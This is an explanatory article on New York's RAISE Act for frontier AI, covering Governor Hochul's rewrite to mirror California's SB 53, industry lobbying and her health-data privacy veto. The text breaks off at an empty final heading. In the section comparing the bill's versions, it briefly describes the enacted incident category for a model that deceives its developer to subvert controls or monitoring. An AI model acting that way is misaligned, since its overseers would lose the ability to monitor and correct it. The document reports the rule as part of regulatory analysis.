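# Governor Hochul's AI economic agenda and the politics of frontier AI regulation in New York

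## The RAISE Act and the changes Hochul asked for

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. It requires companies that build these models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. Both houses of the legislature passed it on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat in office since 2021, signed it on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature rewrite most of it in the new year along the lines of California's SB 53. The rewritten Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

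Alex Bores, a Manhattan member of the Assembly (the lower house), and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator from Brooklyn, sponsored the bill. Both are Democrats. They were concerned with rare, very large harms rather than everyday complaints about AI such as biased hiring software. The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model causes or materially enables. The harm must come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts with no meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

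The bill applied to "frontier models", a term for the most capable models of the day. Because capability is hard to define in a statute, the bill defined these models by the scale of their training. A model qualified if its training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations and the computing for its final training run alone cost more than $100 million at average US cloud prices. The duties fell on "large developers", those that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models.

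Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with limited redactions, and send that version to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. It had to keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to put safeguards in place, and it could not release the model at all if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Lawmakers had already dropped two other ideas before the June vote. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the bill as Bores introduced it also required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. (The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* still lists an annual independent audit among the Act's requirements,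 but the text that passed contains none.)

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is California's law on the same subject. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, more than three months after the vote in Albany, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model but reserves its heavier duties for "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. It gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident and caps fines at $1 million per violation.

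### How a governor rewrites a bill

A governor of New York has more power over the wording of laws than her veto alone would suggest, mostly because of timing. She has ten days to act on a bill, but *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post urging readers to lobby her, explains that a tacit understanding stretches that limit. According to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), the RAISE Act reached her only in December, and she had until 20 December to decide. By then the regular session was long over, and a veto would have forced the sponsors to start over. At that point a governor can send the sponsors and legislative leaders a marked-up text, known as a redline, and offer to sign the bill in exchange for the changes. If they agree, she signs the bill as it passed, and in January the leaders introduce a second bill, the chapter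 amendment, which changes the new law. Either side may refuse, but the sponsors then lose their bill, while the governor keeps existing law. Berman and Oberfield say Hochul uses this procedure actively, and MultiState reports that she threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless she got California's text.

### The three versions

Hochul's redline went out on 9 December. Her spokesperson would not discuss its details, so the public account relies on anonymous sources who had read it. Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* (2025) that it replaced the entire text of the bill with SB 53's, with minimal changes. Sources who spoke to Axios for *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) and to The American Prospect gave similar descriptions.

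The middle column of the table below draws on those reports and on City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The June bill column draws on the bill's text. The last column draws on the text of the chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), which Hochul signed into law on 27 March 2026.

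| | June 2025 bill | Redline of 9 December 2025, as reported | Deal of 19 December 2025, as enacted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of a frontier model with more than $100 million in total computing costs for such models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates |
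| Deployment prohibition | Yes, where release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| What counts as an incident | Critical harm, or certain events (such as theft of a model) that give demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of it | Events that have already caused harm | Three kinds of event that involve actual harm, and one (a model deceiving its developer) that need not |
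| Deadline for reporting | 72 hours from learning of the incident or having reason to believe in it | 15 days, and only for a definite incident | 72 hours from determining that it happened or having reason to believe so |
| Maximum fines | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | $1 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; large frontier developers only |
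| Distilled models | Frontier models if their computing cost exceeds $5 million | No provision | No provision; such a model counts only if it passes 10²⁶ operations |
| Oversight office | None; reports go to the attorney general and the homeland security division | None reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |

The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, but companies must still report a much narrower range of events than under the June bill. Under that bill, a developer would have had to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Under the enacted text, theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The one category that requires no injury covers a model that deceives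 its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lapowsky described the redline as requiring disclosure only after harm has occurred, which would be too strong a description of the enacted law. It was probably too strong for the redline as well, if that document kept to SB 53's definitions.

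Nothing in the enacted text directly replaces the deployment prohibition. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it reviews risks before deciding to release a model, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't comply with that framework. A company that promises to withhold any model above a certain level of danger must therefore keep its promise. But the company sets those terms itself and may change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. The June bill set the standard in law, though loosely, since it never defined "unreasonable". It also allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction, whereas the enacted section on violations provides only for fines.

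The distillation clause did less than its defenders suggested, because the June bill placed duties only on large developers. Distillation means using a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Lapowsky reports that the clause was meant to ensure New York's rules reached companies such as China's DeepSeek, and one of her sources complained that the redline "just let China off the hook". But a company whose only frontier model was a distilled one that cost $6 million to train would have had no duties under the bill until its total spending on computing for frontier models passed $100 million.

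The enacted law is broader than the June bill on some points. Its threshold for "catastrophic risk" is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, whereas the June bill required 100. It sets no minimum training cost, so a model does not fall outside the law as computing gets cheaper, and it counts the computing used for later fine-tuning. Large frontier developers must send the state summaries of any risk assessments they make of models they use internally, by default every three months. They must also register, name their principal owners and fund the new office, which may add reporting requirements by regulation. City & State also credits the legislators with tightening the wording on frameworks, so that a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk rather than how it "approaches" it. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

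Both versions exempt universities engaged in academic research. The enacted one also exempts Empire AI, the state-backed consortium of New York universities and foundations that runs shared AI supercomputers. Overall, the law is clearly weaker than the June bill, mainly because it drops the prohibition and cuts the fines to a tenth, but it is somewhat stronger than SB 53.

### A laboratory with no revenue

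A hypothetical laboratory illustrates the change in who has the main duties. It has no revenue, no larger company controls it, and it has spent $150 million on training a model. The whole sum went on computing for the final training run, which passed 10²⁶ operations.

Under the June bill, this laboratory is a large developer, so all the bill's requirements apply to it. It must publish a protocol, keep its test records, report incidents within 72 hours and withhold the model if the risk is unreasonable. A first violation could cost it up to $10 million, a fifteenth of what it spent on training, and each later violation up to $30 million, a fifth of that spending.

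A laboratory with no revenue would escape the main duties under the redline, including publishing a safety framework, however capable its model. If the redline kept SB 53's two tiers of developer, the laboratory would still have to publish a short report with each new model and report serious incidents.

The enacted law does contain those lighter duties. When the laboratory releases the model, it must publish a few basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, supported languages and any restrictions on use. It must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and it must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the section on fines applies only to large frontier developers. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* correctly described the incident rules as covering "both big and small models", but this laboratory could not be fined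 for breaking them. It could be fined if a company with more than $500 million in revenue bought it, or in the year after its own revenue passed that mark.

The number of laboratories that fit this description is open to dispute. City & State points out that many AI developers raise millions or billions in venture capital while earning little or nothing. MultiState holds that the spending test and the revenue test both catch the most advanced developers. I think these views are compatible, because established companies meet either threshold, while a well-funded newcomer can meet the spending threshold before it has enough sales to meet the revenue one. The revenue test also catches some companies that the June bill would have missed. A firm with billions in sales that trained a model past 10²⁶ operations for $80 million would be exempt under the June text and fully covered under the enacted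 one.

### From passage to enforcement

- **12 June 2025:** Both houses pass the RAISE Act.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53 in California.
- **9 December 2025:** Hochul proposes to replace the bill with SB 53's text.
- **19 December 2025:** Hochul signs the June bill, after agreeing the amendments with the legislature.
- **6 January 2026:** Lawmakers introduce the chapter amendment. It clears the second house on 11 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
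- **27 March 2026:** Hochul signs the amendment, which moves the start date to 2027. The June text was due to take effect ninety days after her first signature, on 19 March, so on a literal reading the stricter law was in force for about a week.
- **10 November 2026:** The new office, now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opens its registration portal, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports.
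- **17 November 2026:** Attorney General Letitia James announces a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).
- **1 January 2027:** The Act takes effect, and large frontier developers must have registered.

In her signing memo, quoted by Berman and Oberfield, Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". That objection could explain why she wanted to change the vague phrase "unreasonable risk". It doesn't explain replacing a threshold of $100 million in computing costs with one of $500 million in revenue, or cutting the fine from $10 million to $1 million, because the original figures were just as specific. Her opening proposal would also have given New York a near copy of rules that the largest developers already had to follow in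 California. She may have wanted this because she thought a single standard was better policy, because she feared for New York's place in the AI industry, or because she gave way to companies and donors with an election eleven months away.

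## Hochul's own account: one standard shared with California

Hochul publicly defended the rewrite by arguing that the two leading technology states should hold AI developers to the same rules while Washington fails to act. In her signing statement, quoted by Axios, she said the law builds on California's framework and creates "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". In another line, quoted by CIO Dive, she called the Act a "strong and sensible standard" for the biggest developers. On 8 December, the day before her redline went out, she told reporters that the federal government should provide protection, but that it would be "devastating" if Washington stopped governors from protecting their citizens. "We are an AI supportive state," she added, according to the public radio station WSHU's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill to mirror California's,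 sources say*.

Her office also presented growth and safety as compatible. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, by Andrews, reports that the office's press release credited AI with life-changing medicines and the automation of dull work before noting its "potential for serious risks". Gounardes, who had fought her over the text, also said that innovation and safety need not conflict.

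The best independent version of the argument is *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws*, by Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They note that opponents of state regulation had predicted conflicting rules. Because New York copied California, developers of frontier models faced little extra work, and the case for Congress to override state laws became a little weaker. Legislators in Michigan and Utah have introduced bills that overlap with SB 53. On this view, a stricter New York law would have protected people somewhat better but might have broken up a consensus that could otherwise spread.

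Hochul gave a different reason in her signing memo. Neither California nor uniformity appears in the passages that Davis Wright Tremaine and Berman and Oberfield quote. She objected that the bill was not specific enough and described the agreed changes as "certain clarifications". One of these was a duty to report incidents within 72 hours, but the June bill already had that deadline, and she had tried to replace it with 15 days in her redline. The closest the quoted passages come to the argument in her press release is a reference to safety frameworks with "standardized criteria". Phillips-Robins and Singer write that she gave no public explanation for moving toward SB 53. That is a little harsh, given her signing statement, but she praised the shared standard without explaining why the stricter clauses had to be removed.

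Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that New York's approach "should be a model for the nation". She also denied that money had played a part, saying that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions" and that the governor judges every bill on its merits and by what is best for New Yorkers. Any governor's office would say the same, so the denial is weak evidence either way.

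### What differing rules would cost a developer

Julie Samuels, president of Tech:NYC, the trade association for the city's technology companies, made the business case for matching laws. She told WSHU that if New York copied SB 53, "there would be a de facto national standard", because every major technology company operates in both states. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step away from "patchwork policy" and toward clearer expectations for companies that work across state lines.

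To see what she had in mind, suppose New York had kept the June bill. A company that trains a model past 10²⁶ operations would first have to work out which duties it owes in each state, based on its revenue for California and its computing costs for New York. Its staff would then write a "frontier AI framework" for California and a "safety and security protocol" for New York. Much of the content would overlap, but the standards differ. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it approaches catastrophic risk. The New York bill required protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if they worked, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The company's lawyers would have to check the same safety measures against both standards and two different definitions of catastrophe.

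Without a shared standard, developers would have to apply two definitions of an incident, meet two deadlines and report to different agencies if something went wrong. They would have to repeat much of this work whenever either state changed its law.

These costs are real, but they come from duplication rather than conflict. In his SB 53 signing message, Newsom spoke of sparing businesses "duplicative or conflicting requirements" if federal standards arrived, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). Laws conflict when a company must break one to obey the other, and nothing in the June bill would have required breaking SB 53. A company could have satisfied both states by following the stricter rule on each point. The burden would also have fallen on companies able to spend more than $100 million on computing, for which a second set of safety documents is a small expense.

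### What a copy adds

Large developers had to obey SB 53 whatever New York did. Lapowsky compares Hochul's proposal with the near-identical privacy laws that the technology industry has promoted in many states. Copying a privacy law gives residents rights they would not have under another state's law. But SB 53 puts duties on companies, and New Yorkers can read the frameworks that developers publish for California. Lapowsky concludes that copying the law was largely redundant, and that the main change was that New York's attorney general could punish violators too. One of her sources saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto".

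This objection also weakens Samuels's argument. According to The Hill, experts had already suggested in September 2025 that California's law might become a de facto national standard on its own. If Hochul had wanted only to give companies a single rulebook, vetoing New York's bill would have worked better than copying California's law, because companies would then have answered to one state instead of two.

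New York still gained something by copying California's law. A second attorney general can act if the first lacks the staff or the will to pursue a company over a misleading safety statement. New York's law would also remain in force if California repealed or weakened its own, and it may reach a few companies that SB 53 does not. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), SB 53 has no express territorial limit, but California courts generally presume that the state's laws do not apply outside its borders. SB 53 might therefore not cover a developer that did business in New York and had no ties to California. If Samuels is right about where the major companies operate, very few are in that position.

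Information is probably a bigger gain. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of California's public records and gives New York no right to see them, whereas New York's own law has companies report to the state directly. How New York will use the reports is less clear. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that neither state has set out how officials should analyze them.

### Floor or ceiling

Critics also complained that Hochul had misunderstood the purpose of SB 53. One of Lapowsky's sources said that the law "was always meant to be a floor" and would "suddenly become the ceiling". Bores told WSHU that it was a "good first step that states should build upon". After the signing, Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Andrews that both states' laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line".

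The text of SB 53 mostly supports them. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the definitions of which models and companies the law covers. The Act overrides new local ordinances on the subject but leaves duties under other laws in place. California could not have stopped New York from going further anyway. Newsom has since signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary framework for independent safety evaluations, according to a California Senate press release.

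SB 53 could therefore become a ceiling only if politicians elsewhere chose to treat it as one. The argument for uniformity gives them a reason to do so, because anything a second state adds makes its law differ from the first state's. Opponents had used much the same argument against SB 53 itself. OpenAI warned Newsom that the bill would create duplicative requirements, GovTech reports, and Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would lead to "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes". After Hochul signed, OpenAI's Chris Lehane welcomed the pairing of the two states as "a big step in the right direction", though he still preferred a federal law. His position was consistent, since a company that would rather have no state laws will still prefer two that match to two that differ. But its support for matching laws is poor evidence of how strict they should be.

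A shared standard could also become stricter over time if both states raised it together, but neither law provides for that. California's annual recommendations go to its own legislature, and New York's new office will report to its own governor and legislative leaders starting in 2028. If California acts on its recommendations and New York does not follow, the two laws will diverge.

### The missing prohibition

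Uniformity with California is a poor explanation for dropping the deployment prohibition. SB 53 does not require anyone to release a model, so a company could have withheld one to comply with New York law without breaking any rule in California. The prohibition would also have required little extra work, because the framework that SB 53 requires already covers how a company reviews risks before a release. The June bill would have attached a legal consequence to the result of that review. Bores told WSHU that he wanted to prevent a repeat of the tobacco industry's conduct, when companies learned that cigarettes caused cancer and kept selling them.

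A defender of Hochul could reply that a decision about release affects the whole country in a way that a filing does not. If a New York court barred a model, its developer would have to block users in the state or withhold the model everywhere, and one state's attorney general might in effect decide what people in Ohio could use. This is a serious argument for leaving such a power to the federal government, but Hochul did not make it in her signing statement or in the quoted parts of her memo. It would also apply even if California had no law.

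Her complaint about specificity fits the prohibition better. WSHU reports that industry lobbyists told her the clause was vague and could stifle innovation. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI at the expense of legislative oversight* objected that it gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read the word "reasonable", which is a common difficulty in laws. Hochul's redline removed the clause, though negotiators could have replaced the vague term with a definition, such as a danger threshold in the statute that no released model could exceed.

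### What she was willing to trade

Hochul at first treated her near copy of SB 53 as a best offer, according to City & State. Ten days later she accepted a law that departs from it in ways that matter to companies. For example, a developer that discovers its model has caused a catastrophe must report it to New York within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. If lives are still at risk, both states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Companies will probably write one report within 72 hours and send it to both states, which would make New York's deadline the effective national one.

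The new office could widen the differences between the two laws, because it can write regulations and Cooley finds no comparable power in SB 53. California also has no equivalent of New York's ownership disclosures and fees. New York left out SB 53's whistleblower protections, and Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest this is probably because existing state law may already cover whistleblowers.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text of the chapter amendment, allows the office to let a developer meet its duty to report incidents by following an equivalent federal rule. It offers no such option to a company that has already reported to California. This omission is especially hard to reconcile with a wish to spare companies duplicate work, since a short clause accepting California's filings would have removed much of the duplication, even if the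 rest of the two laws had differed.

Hochul may still have sincerely wanted New York's law to match California's. The San Francisco Public Press found that the provisions New York took from SB 53 match the original by about 95%, and Gounardes told the outlet that her office had insisted on following SB 53 and that the sponsors could not talk her staff out of it. Lapowsky's sources also said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and that the redline ignored those preferences. If the sources are right, Hochul was not simply copying Tech:NYC's requests, which makes it more plausible that she wanted the texts to match.

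Still, she gave up some uniformity to get a deal. She conceded the faster deadline and the new office, which sits within her own administration, but she kept the revenue threshold and excluded the prohibition. The threshold makes the two laws match, but a laboratory with no revenue is exempt from SB 53's main duties, so imposing similar duties on it in New York would not have duplicated any in California.

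## The critics' account: a bill weakened by industry lobbying

Hochul's critics accept that she wanted New York's law to match California's, but they think she wanted this because the technology industry did. David Dayen, executive editor of the progressive magazine The American Prospect, wrote that she had replaced the legislature's bill with language favored by companies and investors who were also raising money for her. He saw this as part of a national strategy in which the industry asked Washington to block state AI laws while also weakening those laws in state capitols. If the states passed only weak laws, he argued, President Trump would hardly need to override them.

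The bill's defenders could also point to the letters legislators received about it, 73 of 79 of which were in favor, according to the San Francisco Public Press. On 12 December, three days after the redline, more than 150 New York parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign the bill as passed. Some of them had lost children to what they called the harms of chatbots and social media. The Tech Oversight Project's *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025) argued that lawmakers had let social media companies regulate themselves for too long and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

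Supporters often cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the RAISE Act and 8% opposed it. Shelter (2025) published the results in *NEW POLL* as sponsored content. His firm, Beacon Research, interviewed 1,002 registered voters online in May 2025, before the legislature settled the final text. The poll found strong support for safety testing, but it did not compare the June bill with a copy of SB 53, which might have polled just as well.

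The parents also expected the bill to stop companies from releasing models such as one that encourages self-harm in minors, but the harm from such a chatbot probably would not have met the bill's definition of critical harm.

### The campaign against the bill

The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups and venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz, began its campaign in June with a memo to legislators. According to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025), the memo opposed several AI bills besides the RAISE Act. After the Act passed, the network turned its lobbying to the governor. Transformer found in state records that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. One contract, with J Strategies, covered "hyperlocal activation services", which meant recruiting New Yorkers to the cause through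 social media, petitions and community outreach.

The network also spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against the Act. These advertisements appeared more than 6 million times from late June. It spent another $57,000 to $70,000 on Facebook advertisements between June and early August, and these appeared about 2 million times. Some gave readers a form letter to send to Hochul. Dayen reports that as her deadline approached, the network texted New Yorkers to urge them to oppose the bill.

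A second group, the AI Alliance, started running ads on 23 November titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". Its members include Meta, IBM and Intel, but also New York University and Cornell. In *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, a report for The Verge, Field (2025) used Meta's public advertising records to estimate that the campaign cost $17,000 to $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. She asked nine of the member universities and engineering schools whether they knew of the campaign, and none answered by publication, so their membership is poor evidence that they opposed the bill.

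Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta lobbied directly and concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, registered to lobby in New York for the first time in July, as Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reports. But lobbying does not always mean opposition, as Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on California's SB 53, a bill it had publicly supported.

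The bill's sponsors said that lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent "millions" trying to kill or dilute it, according to the New York State Senate's press release on the day of the signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Reporters have traced a total of roughly $400,000 to the American Innovators Network and the AI Alliance. The full amount could still run into the millions, because that figure leaves out Alphabet, Meta and Leading the Future, the super PAC that was attacking Bores.

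Even so, $400,000 is a small sum by the standards of New York lobbying. Organizations spent $384.8 million lobbying the state and its local governments in 2025, according to City & State's *NY lobbyists raked in a record $384.8 million last year* (2026), and the tenth-largest spender alone paid $1.8 million. Money also doesn't reliably buy results. A group backed by Airbnb spent $2.3 million that year, much of it to loosen New York City's rules on short-term rentals, and the bill it wanted did not pass. Still, the groups fighting the RAISE Act had to persuade only one official after June, which should cost less than persuading a legislature.

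In January 2026, Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that while negotiating the amendment, "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community". He accused Andreessen Horowitz and industry groups of taking turns publishing attacks on the bill, and joked that they warned it would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". He had earlier told Transformer that he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies fought his child safety legislation two years before, a fight he won while Hochul was governor.

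Bores criticized California venture capital groups rather than the whole industry. He told Transformer that he had sent early drafts to the leading AI companies and that some had engaged seriously with them. The venture capital groups, he said, had declined to suggest edits and then paid for a campaign to kill the bill. So some of the loudest opposition came from investors in AI rather than the developers the bill would have regulated.

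### What the lobbyists asked for and what they got

Some of the industry's objections had succeeded before the bill reached Hochul. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter to legislative leaders from nine signatories, attacked an early version for requiring annual audits and tying fines to a company's spending on computing. The June text required no audits and set fixed maximum fines.

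After the vote, the trade associations mainly asked for a veto. Hedger (2025) wrote to Hochul on 17 June on behalf of NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) called for a veto the same day. NetChoice and the American Innovators Network were still pressing her to reject the bill in November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

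By then the industry had another option in SB 53. Axios reported in December that AI companies and startups were urging New York to follow that law more closely. Samuels of Tech:NYC openly asked for this in a statement to Route Fifty (*Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, 2025).

The table compares the main requests with the reported redline and the final deal. It includes the objections in a letter to legislative leaders (AI Alliance, 2025) and on the American Innovators Network's campaign page, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*.

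| Who asked | What they wanted | Redline | Final deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetChoice, in Hedger's letter | A veto; no vague duties about "unreasonable risk"; no forced statements about possible harms | Drops the "unreasonable risk" clause; keeps disclosure duties | Same, with more reporting to the state |
| CCIA | A veto; no liability for what third parties do with a model | Drops the deployment prohibition; keeps duties to assess catastrophic risk | Same |
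| AI Alliance | No bill in this form; no threshold based on computing operations; room for open-source releases | Drops the prohibition; keeps the operations threshold, as in SB 53 | Same |
| American Innovators Network | A veto; objected to the $100 million cost test and the distillation clause | Drops both | Drops both |
| Tech:NYC, quoted by Route Fifty | The same framework as California | Nearly identical text | Mostly the same, with faster reporting and a new office |
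| Parents, in the letter from The Tech Oversight Project | Signature without changes | Replaces the whole bill | Restores the 72-hour deadline, but not the prohibition |

The American Innovators Network gained the most from the rewrite, although it did not get the veto it wanted. It represents startups and their investors, who stood to benefit most from the revenue threshold. On its campaign page, the network had warned that "every startup will eventually be covered" because the $100 million test counted spending over a company's whole life. This was an exaggeration, since a company also had to train a frontier model to be covered. In the *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, released after the signing, the network's director thanked Hochul for amendments that recognized the needs of "Little Tech", but she still complained of a patchwork of state laws.

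But Hochul would have arrived at the same terms by copying SB 53, which has a revenue threshold and no distillation clause. The cases where the lobbyists wanted something different from SB 53 are a better test of their influence. The AI Alliance objected to any threshold based on computing operations, and NetChoice argued that requiring developers to describe potential harms violated the First Amendment. SB 53 contains both the threshold and the disclosures, and Hochul's near copy apparently kept them. She also went further than Tech:NYC wanted, according to Lapowsky's sources. This suggests that her staff adopted California's text as a whole instead of working through the lobbyists' lists.

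The critics' charge then depends mainly on why Hochul chose SB 53, a law that industry lobbyists had already shaped, as her model. The San Francisco Public Press reports that they objected to early versions of the bill, and that late amendments cut its fines, relaxed its reporting rules, narrowed its whistleblower protections and removed outside audits. By copying SB 53, Hochul brought concessions that companies had won in Sacramento into New York law, whatever her motives and whether or not anyone in Albany persuaded her to. This is probably the most solid part of the critics' account.

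The narrow rule on reporting stolen model weights is an example, since New York took it from a late change to SB 53. Gounardes's communications director, Billy Richling, told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors had meant to close a loophole, because they saw the theft itself as "enough of a red flag". (The New York bill passed about three months before California's change, so its authors cannot have been responding to that change when they wrote the clause.)

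### The sponsors' change of tone

In the week of the redline, both sponsors blamed the industry. Gounardes wrote on X that New York could lead on AI safety or "cave to the pressure of the same Big Tech and VC bullies" behind Trump's attempt to block state laws, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure after NY Gov Hochul severely*. Bores told Fox News that "AI oligarchs" were trying to buy statehouses. Three sources told Route Fifty that neither side would move and that they thought a veto was likely if the redline was Hochul's final offer.

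After winning back the 72-hour deadline and gaining an oversight office, the sponsors presented the deal as a victory over the same opponents. Gounardes told City & State that technology and venture capital interests had tried to "literally write their own AI safety laws for us" and that New York now had the strongest law in the country. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, also came to celebrate the deal. On 15 December, its *ICYMI* (2025) publicized calls for Hochul to sign the bill and "Not Water It Down". Five days later, The Tech Oversight Project (2025) applauded the signing as a "Victory Over Big Tech AI Bullying" but did not mention what the sponsors had given up.

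Bores had reason to celebrate a partial win because he was running for Congress on his record, and so did advocates, who need victories to keep supporters engaged. By January Gounardes was more guarded, telling the San Francisco Public Press that he was happy with the result but did not consider the matter closed.

The concessions still count against the strongest version of the critics' account. No industry group had asked for a faster deadline than California's or for a new regulator funded by fees on developers. If Hochul had wanted only to please the bill's opponents, she could have held to her first offer. The legislature would probably have refused it, and the bill would have died with the veto that NetChoice and the American Innovators Network wanted.

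### The health-data veto

Hochul vetoed one of the three bills that technology groups had wanted her to reject, and signed the other two that month. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul urged to veto AI and social media bills* (2025) reported in June that the groups opposed the RAISE Act, a health-data privacy bill and a bill requiring warnings on social media platforms with "addictive" features. She signed the RAISE Act after rewriting it, vetoed the privacy bill on the same day, and signed the social media bill, which NetChoice had also asked her to reject. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) describes this as typical of a governor who has long steered between progressive groups and business.

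The privacy bill, the New York Health Information Privacy Act, would have restricted how businesses used the health data of anyone physically in the state. Businesses would have had to wait at least 24 hours before asking a customer for consent to collect that data, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Gov. Hochul Vetoes Bill With Health-Data Privacy Restrictions* (2025). Supporters mainly wanted to protect people seeking abortions or gender-affirming care. Donna Lieberman, who leads the New York Civil Liberties Union, said in the group's *Gov. Hochul Signs Shield Law, Vetoes Integral Hospital Transparency and Health Data* that Hochul had put the interests of "big tech companies, bad actors, and hostile government entities" before those of New Yorkers.

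Hochul's reasons for vetoing the New York Health Information Privacy Act closely resembled the lobbyists'. On 1 December a coalition that included Tech:NYC sent her a *Request for Veto of S.929/A.2141 (NY Health Information Privacy Act)* (2025). The coalition objected to an "overbroad" definition of health information, "compliance uncertainty" and costs for "consumers, nonprofits, and businesses". In her veto memo, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *New York governor vetoes health information privacy act*, Hochul wrote that the bill's definitions and scope were broad and created uncertainty and "compliance challenges for consumers, businesses and nonprofits alike".

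The similarity suggests that her office had read the letter or heard the same arguments elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the arguments were bad. In Inside Privacy's *New York Governor Vetoes Restrictive Health Privacy Law*, lawyers also found that the bill applied more broadly than similar laws in other states and raised new compliance questions. For example, a company that does not track its users' locations might not know which of them were in New York.

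The coalition also extended far beyond the technology industry, with more than 40 members including bankers, insurers, grocers, pharmacies and chambers of commerce from Buffalo to Long Island. The organized opposition to the RAISE Act, by contrast, came mainly from technology groups and their investors. This difference may help explain why one bill died and the other survived, and it makes the veto weak evidence that Hochul especially defers to the technology industry. In both cases, however, business groups told her that New York should not go beyond what other states required, and she largely agreed.

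Concessions on the privacy bill did not satisfy all of its opponents. In February 2026 its sponsors introduced a new version without some of the language that business groups had fought, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Democrats Push New Health Data Privacy Bill After Hochul Veto* (2026). One member of the coalition, the telemedicine lobby ATA Action (2026), asked Hochul to veto that version too.

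### Access and influence

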